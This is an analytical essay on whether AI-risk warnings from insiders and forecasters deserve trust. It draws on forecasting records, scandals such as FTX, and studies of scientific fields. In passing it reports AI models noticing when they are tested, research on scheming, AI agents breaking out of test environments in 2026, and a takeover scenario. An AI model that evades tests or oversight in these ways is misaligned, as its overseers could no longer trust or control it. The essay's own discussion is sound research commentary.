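Amodei, the best-known company head, is convincingly sincere. He can't have invented his fear to sell shares in Anthropic, because he was discussing the danger eight years before he founded the company. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology, he took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped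 they could learn to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win.

Despite this record, the warnings could still be useful as marketing. A sincere belief can be good for business, and a founder who is rewarded for expressing it may express it more often. The evidence on whether the warnings have helped business is mixed. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that critics blamed Amodei's talk of lost jobs and concentrated power for growing hostility to AI, which is a bad result for marketing. It also reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter. Useful products probably explain most of that growth, but the warnings didn't drive customers away.

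If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, that is another reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing, because a company that profited from fear would want its executives to sound more frightened in public than in private.

Alexander's best evidence against the idea that companies manufactured the whole issue is that outside experts are also concerned. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed have no shares to promote. His stronger claim, that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than anyone else, goes beyond his evidence, because he doesn't compare the two groups' survey answers. Some of the independent experts he cites are also less independent than they sound. Geoffrey Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Paul Christiano, who later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, had been on a safety team with Amodei at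 OpenAI, which he left in 2021.

This does little to answer the charge of distraction, which is about the effect of the warnings, not the motive for them. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that effect in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it without making them less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence about readers' worries, but it doesn't answer Ball's objection, which is about whom journalists treat as experts.

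The objection about regulatory capture also partly survives the reply. Brockman backs a political group that fights much state-level regulation, which would be odd if fear-driven regulation obviously benefited the leading companies. But companies can want different rules, or prefer one weak national law to many strict local ones. A sincere executive can also write self-serving rules without noticing. Karpf's objection therefore stands even if everything Alexander says about Amodei's past is true, and it is sensible to judge each proposal by what it would do. For example, outside evaluators with real access would constrain Anthropic, while an agreement that let today's leading companies limit how fast newcomers advance would protect it.

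The factual claims about the network of funders seem mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Companies routinely give newspapers interviews before announcing a product, and friends and allies naturally share a message they agree with. It is also hard to see how Moskovitz and Tallinn would profit from a viral thread that accuses a company they partly own of gambling with everyone's lives. Goertzel has a better point about Coxon's biography, which doesn't support some readers' belief that what he saw at work converted him.

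The sceptics' interests matter too. Musk owns an AI company that competes with Anthropic, and within days of calling the episode a psy op he responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. If someone would say AI was safe whether or not it was, their reassurance should carry as little weight as a warning from someone selling AI.

### Sincere people can be wrong

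Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he believes what he says. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone.

In the example of the speaker who makes a sacrifice to warn, the listener's belief rose to 60% because such a speaker rarely gives false alarms. That assumes greed or vanity would cause most false alarms, since a large sacrifice deters greedy and vain people but not someone who is honestly mistaken. Suppose a researcher was already convinced of the danger before joining a company, and would quit and warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.5 if it isn't. This researcher gives up just as much as the speaker who made a sacrifice, but the listener's belief should rise only to 23%, as it did for the speaker who profited from alarm.

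This is why Goertzel's account of Coxon's past matters, even though it reveals nothing discreditable, and why agreement among Anthropic's staff counts for less than agreement among strangers. According to the reporter who interviewed him, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety (PBS transcript, TPT). If worried people choose to work at Anthropic, we should expect to find many worried people there.

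An insider's credibility depends on the claim. Coxon is an excellent witness that many people building AI privately fear it, because he worked with them and several confirmed it under their own names. He is a fairly good witness on how the models behave. He told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact", and outside researchers can check whether models do this. He is a much weaker witness on whether the companies will cut corners, since he reported seeing no case of it at Anthropic. Nothing he observed at work settles whether AI will cause human extinction, so his view on that is a personal judgement, as is Hubinger's 10% estimate.

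Ball is therefore right that journalists should have asked how these researchers could know. But he goes too far if he means that the warnings have no value. When the person in charge of solving a problem admits to having no plan, readers learn something from the admission even if they ignore that person's probability estimate.

### Whom do people trust on AI?

Surveys suggest that people who speak from inside AI companies start with little trust. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. AI experts were nearly as doubtful, at 55%. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and slightly fewer had that much confidence in technology companies.

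Respondents to these surveys said who should build AI, not whose warnings they believe. Someone who thinks a company is irresponsible may dismiss its chief executive's warning as a sales pitch but readily believe a former employee who calls it irresponsible. Distrust of the industry could therefore have helped Coxon.

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how people respond to the same AI warning from a chief executive, a current employee, a professor and a researcher who had just given up shares, though it would be easy to run. The closest evidence is the research on climate scientists' carbon footprints, in which people were less willing to take advice from researchers who didn't follow it themselves. If that carries over, people should find Coxon more believable than Amodei, who gave much the same warning and kept building the models.

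## Do failed predictions and scandals damage the whole field?

It will be years before anyone can check Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. Older public forecasts about climate and AI have had time to prove right or wrong, and in 2024 a judge sent one of the AI safety field's largest donors to prison for fraud. Critics often cite a prediction with the wrong date or a disgraced donor as a reason to distrust everyone in a field. The evidence suggests they have a better case when someone was dishonest than when someone made an honest mistake.

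### Hansen's 1988 projections

In June 1988 James Hansen, who led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. That year he and his colleagues published temperature projections for three scenarios. In Scenario A greenhouse gases built up quickly, in C people cut emissions drastically, and B lay in between. Hansen's team thought B was perhaps the most plausible.

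Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared the scenarios with what happened up to 2017. Scenario B projected about 54% too much warming, which critics emphasized around the thirtieth anniversary of the testimony. But a climate projection combines a guess about future emissions with a physical model of the warming they cause, and much of Hansen's error came from the guess. He expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial chemicals such as those once common in refrigerators) than people released. As a result, the extra heating from human activity grew 27% faster in Scenario B than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the physical model itself overestimated warming by about 20%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

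Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections. Ten matched the observed warming without correction, and 14 did after a similar correction for emissions. Of the seven that missed at first, four were too warm and three too cool. One of the researchers worked at Hansen's old institute, but the team published its data and code, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis. The team could separate Hansen's bad guess from his fairly good physics only because he had published his assumptions along with his projected temperatures.

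Some climate scientists may be so wary of raising a false alarm that they underestimate change. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples include the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suspect that professional norms such as restraint and moderation make scientists favour the less alarming figure.

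Naomi Oreskes described some of the earlier evidence in Scientific American. A 2007 comparison found that projections had been too low for temperature and sea level. A year later, another researcher found that seas had risen faster than forecast in two of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. A 2009 review of hundreds of papers found several underestimates and no overestimates.

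Using a longer record, Hausfather and colleagues found that projections of global temperature were not systematically too high or too low. The bias therefore seems more likely for particular effects that scientists understand less well, such as melting ice. Even there, people can exaggerate the bias. When a newspaper essay argued that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, the climate researcher Alexis Berg replied on Science Feedback that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

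### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known failed forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. That ten-year limit has now passed. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's talk, reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

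Hinton clearly gave bad career advice. The job figures are weaker evidence against his technical claim, because employment also depends on how many scans doctors order. Radiology experts interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* credited an ageing population and rising demand for imaging. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, which is generous to himself given that he had told people to stop training radiologists at once.

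A young doctor wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen careers other than radiology because of predictions like Hinton's, and noted that the country then ran short of radiologists. A few lost trainees can't explain a national shortage, but the story is easy to remember and to use against Hinton.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Hinton's failed prediction has made people trust his later warnings less. It is a fair reason to doubt any date he gives. However, he doesn't always expect AI to arrive too soon, since until 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were decades away.

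### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The most closely watched forecast from within the AI safety field is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming in early 2027, goes on to improve itself, and is far more capable than any human by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and the AI destroys humanity, and in the other, they slow down and people keep control. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

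AI 2027 is set in the year its authors thought most likely, not their median, the year by which they thought the chance reached 50%. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect to wait longer. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 shortly before publication. He and his colleagues considered setting the story a year later but decided that rewriting it would take too long. They explained this in a footnote, which far fewer people will have read than the title.

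Their medians then moved later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit Kokotajlo leads, gives the history of his forecasts and those of his co-author Eli Lifland. The dates are for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
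| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported this as a delay to the apocalypse, typically with headlines like the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Several outlets compared the year previously given as most likely with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo.

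Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, had already called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argued that the United States had built its AI policy on a fantasy, and he reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus was right that many readers had taken 2027 too literally. But he also wrote that the AI in the scenario was not coming in 2027, and a median forecast of 2030 leaves a real chance that it will.

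In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised this to about 75% when more data came in. They had expected the best model to score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. They had predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. They chose both the predictions and the method of averaging, but another method would have given them a better mark, and readers can look up each result.

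The predicted dates began to move earlier again in the spring. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change followed in November, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this estimate that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028.

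Even people who share their concerns disagreed about how far to follow them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He also complains that people who waited for METR's report should have changed their minds months earlier. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent but concedes that those who expected rapid progress have a better forecasting record than many of their critics. He mentions Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well.

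Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and reached a similar conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, though slightly. If he is right, the AI forecasters who worried about looking foolish erred in the same direction as Brysse's climate scientists.

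The AI 2027 authors have some credibility as honest forecasters, but less as precise ones. They moved their dates in both directions, listed their mistakes and paid a $500 bounty to a critic who found errors in their model. But in August 2026 even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed of progress they inferred from METR's report three months later. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude from their work that very powerful AI may come soon, but should be more cautious about relying on the specific year they predict.

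### Why a risk estimate is hard to refute

Kokotajlo's forecasts can visibly fail when a date passes, but most estimates of extinction risk can't. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10% over ten years, spread evenly, and a sceptic's is 0.1%. The chance of surviving the first year is about 99% if Hubinger is right and 99.99% if the sceptic is. A listener who thought them equally likely to be right should therefore reduce their confidence in Hubinger from 50% to 49.7% after one safe year, and only to 47% after ten.

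A more extreme estimate, such as Marcus Williams's reported 70% within three years, is easier to test. Against the same sceptic, three safe years would cut the listener's confidence in him from 50% to 23%, but only if governments and companies had done little in the meantime, as his estimate assumed. A correct prediction could not raise that confidence, because nobody would survive the disaster.

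Forecasters can make their views easier to check by also predicting what should happen along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the company's loose prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to be proved true or false. It gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, but gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all. Intermediate predictions mostly test beliefs about what AI will be able to do, though, so someone could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong that the resulting AI would want to harm anyone.

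### Does admitting doubt lower trust?

Public figures may leave out their doubts because they fear that people won't listen to someone who sounds unsure. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on topics such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single number, some saw it with a range, and others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range did little or no harm to their trust in the number or its source, while the vaguer wording did somewhat more.

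An unemployment figure with a margin of error is very different from a guess about superintelligence. Research on Covid-19 offers a closer comparison because it concerned frightening projections that changed. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and found that emphasising uncertainty in projections could reduce trust. Downplaying the uncertainty could win more support at first, but that gain could shrink or become a loss once the projections were reversed.

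Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) found much the same with 328 British adults. Half read a confident government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then saw conflicting information, and those who had read the confident announcement lost more trust in the government.

A confident forecaster may do better than a cautious one until a forecast turns out wrong. The results support putting a range of years in the first sentence of AI 2027, where journalists would see it. But the experiments measured reactions within minutes, and nobody has tested how people react to a forecast that changes every few months for years.

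### What retractions do to a scientist's neighbours

The best measurements of spillover come from studies of retracted scientific papers. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2015) studied more than 1,100 retractions in the life sciences. They compared citations of closely related papers published before each retraction with citations of similar papers that weren't closely related to a retracted one. After the retraction, the related papers received 5–10% fewer citations, and the loss lasted. New papers and funding in the affected areas also fell.

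The loss was larger after fraud or misconduct than after an honest mistake. Some of the loss is probably sensible, since a paper that relies on an invented result should be cited less, and scientists may leave a line of research that proved unproductive.

Guilt by association is a more likely explanation for why collaborators are cited less. Katrin Hussinger and Maikel Pellens (2019) followed scientists who had once worked with someone later found guilty of misconduct but had no part in the case. These collaborators were afterwards cited 8–9% less often than comparable scientists.

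Fame can make the penalty worse for the person responsible. In a 2017 study, Azoulay and two colleagues found that after a retraction, citations of an author's earlier work fell by about 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake. If other scientists treat forecasts the same way, Hinton's radiology error should do his colleagues very little harm. But citations reflect only specialists' behavior, and the public may distinguish less carefully between fraud and error.

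### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails proved fraud. They most often quoted one in which a scientist described a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a set of tree-ring data.

Several inquiries in Britain and the United States found no fabrication. The former civil servant Muir Russell, who led the most detailed one, concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. But he criticised them and the university for a lack of openness, and called the graph behind the "trick" email misleading because its makers had not explained how they combined tree-ring data with thermometer readings.

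Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared national surveys of Americans from late 2008 and January 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening had fallen from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists on the subject from 83% to 74%. The Climategate emails probably don't explain all of this, because the Pew Research Center had already found a drop from 71% to 57% on a similar question by early October 2009, more than a month before the emails came out. The recession probably explains part of the decline, since people worry less about the climate when they fear for their jobs.

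The emails did some harm. About half of those who had followed the story told Leiserowitz and colleagues that it had made them trust climate scientists less, but most Americans had not followed it. Those who lost trust were mainly conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, some of whom may have welcomed a reason for doubts they already had. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith later found that internet searches for phrases such as "global warming hoax" rose sharply after the release, but the effect was gone within months.

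### The collapse of FTX

The AI safety field's own scandal involved a donor. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022 after customers tried to withdraw their money and much of it was missing. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had been the most famous supporter of effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill had encouraged him to earn a fortune so that he could give it away.

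The financial damage was immediate. The FTX Future Fund had opened that February, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments in AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its staff resigned as FTX collapsed, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had already received money worried they might have to return it. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, later agreed to pay back nearly $27 million. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers also sought information from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received.

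The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for grants. But it paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective to be. The field had so few large donors that losing one made funding scarcer even for people who had never dealt with FTX.

Effective altruism's reputation suffered most among people who already knew of it. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed more than 6,000 American adults earlier in 2022, about 7% said they had heard of effective altruism, and fewer than 3% could show that they knew what it was. Most of the public therefore had no opinion of it to change. After the collapse, Rethink Priorities found that members' satisfaction with the movement had dropped by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and that almost a third had lost substantial trust in its leaders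 or public figures. The true loss was probably larger, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer.

The name has also become useful to opponents. When Thayer and Goertzel traced Coxon's links to effective altruist money in 2026, they could expect many readers to find them suspicious. FTX is probably one reason, though the movement had also made enemies through its influence on AI policy.

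There is little sign of similar damage to the research. Bankman-Fried's crime had nothing to do with any finding about AI, so no one had a scientific reason to stop citing the work he paid for. McAleese's estimate of the field's full-time workforce rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The field might have grown faster with the missing grants, though the release of ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse makes this hard to tell. But Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists signed the extinction statement only six months after the collapse, alongside people whose work FTX had funded.

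## How does prominence change what a field studies and believes?

Hinton's radiology forecast and the collapse of FTX mainly affect what outsiders think of AI safety. Famous people in a field can also influence which problems their colleagues work on and which arguments they take seriously, as has happened in genetics for decades.

### Publicity and controversy in genetics

The sociologist Simone Rödder interviewed 55 genome researchers in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, some of whom had appeared in the media repeatedly. She found that only a minority had taken on the role of talking to the public, mainly to secure public and private research money. She therefore concluded that policymakers' claim that this role was now part of a scientist's job was "policy talk rather than an empirical fact".

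Scientists were deeply ambivalent about colleagues who became publicly prominent. Scientists want to decide among themselves who deserves a scientific reputation, and newspaper fame gives a researcher something very like that reputation without their peers' consent. A genome researcher could therefore face both pressure to appear in public and disapproval for doing so.

If money is the main reason to seek publicity, publicity probably affects what a field studies. A topic whose leading researcher is good on television may win grants that would have been better spent on a duller topic. Rödder did not test this, because she interviewed researchers about their roles and did not trace their funding.

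Behaviour genetics, the study of how genes affect behaviour, fared worse. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky tells its history in *Misbehaving Science* (2014). Its founders in the 1960s wanted psychologists, geneticists and animal researchers to work together, and they mostly avoided the subject of race. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published a long article suggesting that genes might explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans, and the uproar that followed spread to the whole field.

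Many behaviour geneticists defended Jensen's right to publish even if they disagreed with him, and they came to treat attacks on him as attacks on themselves. Critics such as the geneticist Richard Lewontin had technical objections to how the field estimated the influence of genes, but they were also open about their politics, which made it easy for behaviour geneticists to dismiss those objections. Meanwhile, many animal researchers and geneticists, who could do their work elsewhere, gradually left the field. Psychologists who studied twins and adopted children stayed, and their methods came to dominate.

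Panofsky can't show how the field would have developed without Jensen, and twin studies might have become dominant anyway. But his account suggests how a public controversy could change a field's beliefs without changing anyone's mind, because the people who dislike the controversy leave. This could happen in AI safety, since a researcher who doesn't want friends to ask about airstrikes on data centres can do much the same work and call it security or robustness.

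### After a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measures how much a leading scientist shapes a subject by comparing subfields that lost one with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. An algorithm that groups papers by content identified the small subfields in which each had been publishing.

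After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers made up for the lost ones. These outsiders produced about 38% more papers that became among the most-cited 1%, but hardly any more little-cited papers. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier research.

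Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept rivals out by controlling grants and journals. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure on that person's own subject, and most of the newcomers did enter subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. However, after a star died, collaborators who formed a close-knit group or held positions that controlled funding or publication did seem able to keep newcomers out.

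Applying this to AI safety takes some care. The study defines stars by their funding, citations, patents and honours, so Hinton would qualify as a star of machine learning, but Yudkowsky's prominence has other sources. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, which has many small subfields. The AI safety workforce also nearly tripled in three years while the field's leaders were alive and speaking publicly, so their fame can't have deterred newcomers very much, though it may have deterred those who disagreed with them. The study also doesn't show that a field would be better off without its stars, since some of the subfields it examined might never have existed without them.

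The finding about close-knit groups that control money seems the most relevant, because critics describe AI safety in just those terms.

### How ideas spread in AI safety

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, studies how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. The paper calls the field an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

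These activities reinforce one another. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career in AI safety. The student then takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading research on the same community's forums. In an interview on *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people in the field quickly build on each other's forum posts, without peer review, because they think the problem is urgent. She also described a shared canon that includes *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books. The field also has polling organisations that measure how many people fear AI and pass the figures to journalists and policymakers.

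A donor can change what researchers study without changing what they believe. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she began the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was about to give a small, tight-knit group much more influence. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy time off from teaching and regarded it as just another grant.

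Ahmed, a critic of the field, attributes much of its success to hype. Her description of how ideas travel seems accurate, but forums, a reading list and generous donors would spread a true idea just as well as a false one. Prizes can also reward dissent. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI, though FTX went bankrupt before the fund could award the money.

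People inside the field make some of the same complaints. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them what mistakes the movement had made. The table shows how many raised each of the main themes.

| Mistake | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
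| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leaders | 4 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

These counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone.

The complaint about theory was mostly about Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments. For example, Alex Turner, one of the respondents, said that Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* against reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good results, because the AI would learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner thinks this may happen in some systems but that the method doesn't make it inevitable. If he is right, many people learned a mistake about a basic training method from one of the field's most widely read books.

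Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work. When researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, were doing most of it, nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on. Now that such models exist, he thinks the best research is all empirical.

McLean chose respondents partly for the diversity of their opinions, and everyone he approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the organisation that respondents criticised most had little chance to answer. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that published the interviews, also has a stake in the argument. Its founder, Adam Gleave, was a respondent and said he didn't find long, abstract arguments particularly compelling.

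### The divide between safety and ethics

Two of the eight who called AI safety insular were referring to its poor relations with AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as biased algorithms. Gleave pointed out that researchers in both fields want independent audits and more testing of AI systems before release.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 by keyword, then had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

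This figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the papers they had written, so co-authors tend to get the same label. The two sides also overlap considerably, since 51% of these authors had work that matched keywords from both. Another of their measures suggests a smaller gap. They found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

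Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the two communities depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so this dependence seems to mostly reflect how AI researchers collaborate in general.

The study can't show whether public quarrels caused the separation. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can't have helped collaboration, but the two groups also trained in different subjects and use different methods, so they might have stayed apart anyway. The gap could also be wider than conference papers suggest, because a lot of AI safety research appears only on forums. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would put both groups in the same field, but adopting it wouldn't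 by itself lead them to work together.

### The argument that the field is too insular

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes the complaint further. Donors with ties to effective altruism fund much of the independent research. The people they fund live mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many are friends, housemates or partners of people at the AI companies. Transformer argues that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth, and that outsiders seldom correct them because so much of the work bypasses academic review. Transformer deserves some credit for candour, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the biggest of these donors.

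The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods.

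Hendrycks may be wrong about the influence of grantmakers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which tracks money and attention across the field, attributes only about $1 million in grants to interpretability and calculates that it receives about 37 times the scientific attention expected from that sum. Anthropic's influence is more plausible, because a company's spending on its own research doesn't count as a grant, and young researchers may copy a famous laboratory without anyone paying them to.

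Transformer's other example is research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this research to 1970s experiments in which scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the animals' signs. They noted that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. The comparison is less damaging after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. But breaking out of a test environment doesn't prove that a model is scheming, so the advice to interpret its behaviour cautiously still holds.

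Insularity also has benefits. People who know and trust each other can share results immediately. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Academic review is slow, and in computer science it is often poor. Some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But outsiders have less reason to trust results that haven't been reviewed. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded research on aligning AI as very fringe.

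### How deference creates apparent agreement

In a small, well-connected field, a prominent person's opinion can reach almost everyone. Newcomers can't check every argument about AI risk, so many adopt the estimate of someone they admire. The forum essay *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who are confused by the arguments but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". Newcomers may then present the borrowed estimate as their own in conversations and surveys. The next newcomer hears it from several people and counts each as independent support, even though repeating one argument adds little evidence, as with the endorsements of 2023.

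An invented example shows how quickly agreement can appear. Ten newcomers each estimate the risk of catastrophe alone, giving 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, with a median of 7.5%. Then a famous researcher says 50%, and each newcomer moves halfway towards that figure. Their estimates now run from 25.5% to 45%, with a median of about 29%. The median has almost quadrupled and the spread has halved. An eleventh newcomer would see broad agreement, though the first ten have learned nothing about AI except one person's opinion of it.

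Deference can also lower estimates. If the same ten people had admired a sceptic who said 0%, their median would have fallen to just under 4%, and they would again have seemed to agree more than they did. Groups that are confident AI is safe should check for this too.

The evidence that people in AI safety defer to prominent figures is suggestive but thin. Four of McLean's respondents raised the problem. One of them, Turner, complained of "hero worship" towards leaders such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Paul Christiano, and another, Ole Jorgensen, thought that many people defer without realising it. The effective altruists surveyed in February 2026 also gave risk estimates close to those of the famous figures. Deference could explain this, but the two groups may also have found the same arguments convincing.

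A survey could separate the two explanations fairly well by asking people for both the estimate they would reach alone and the one they hold after considering other people's opinions. If the first estimates were much more spread out than the second, deference would be the likely explanation. McLean asked his respondents to reason for themselves rather than defer, and they disagreed more than he had expected.

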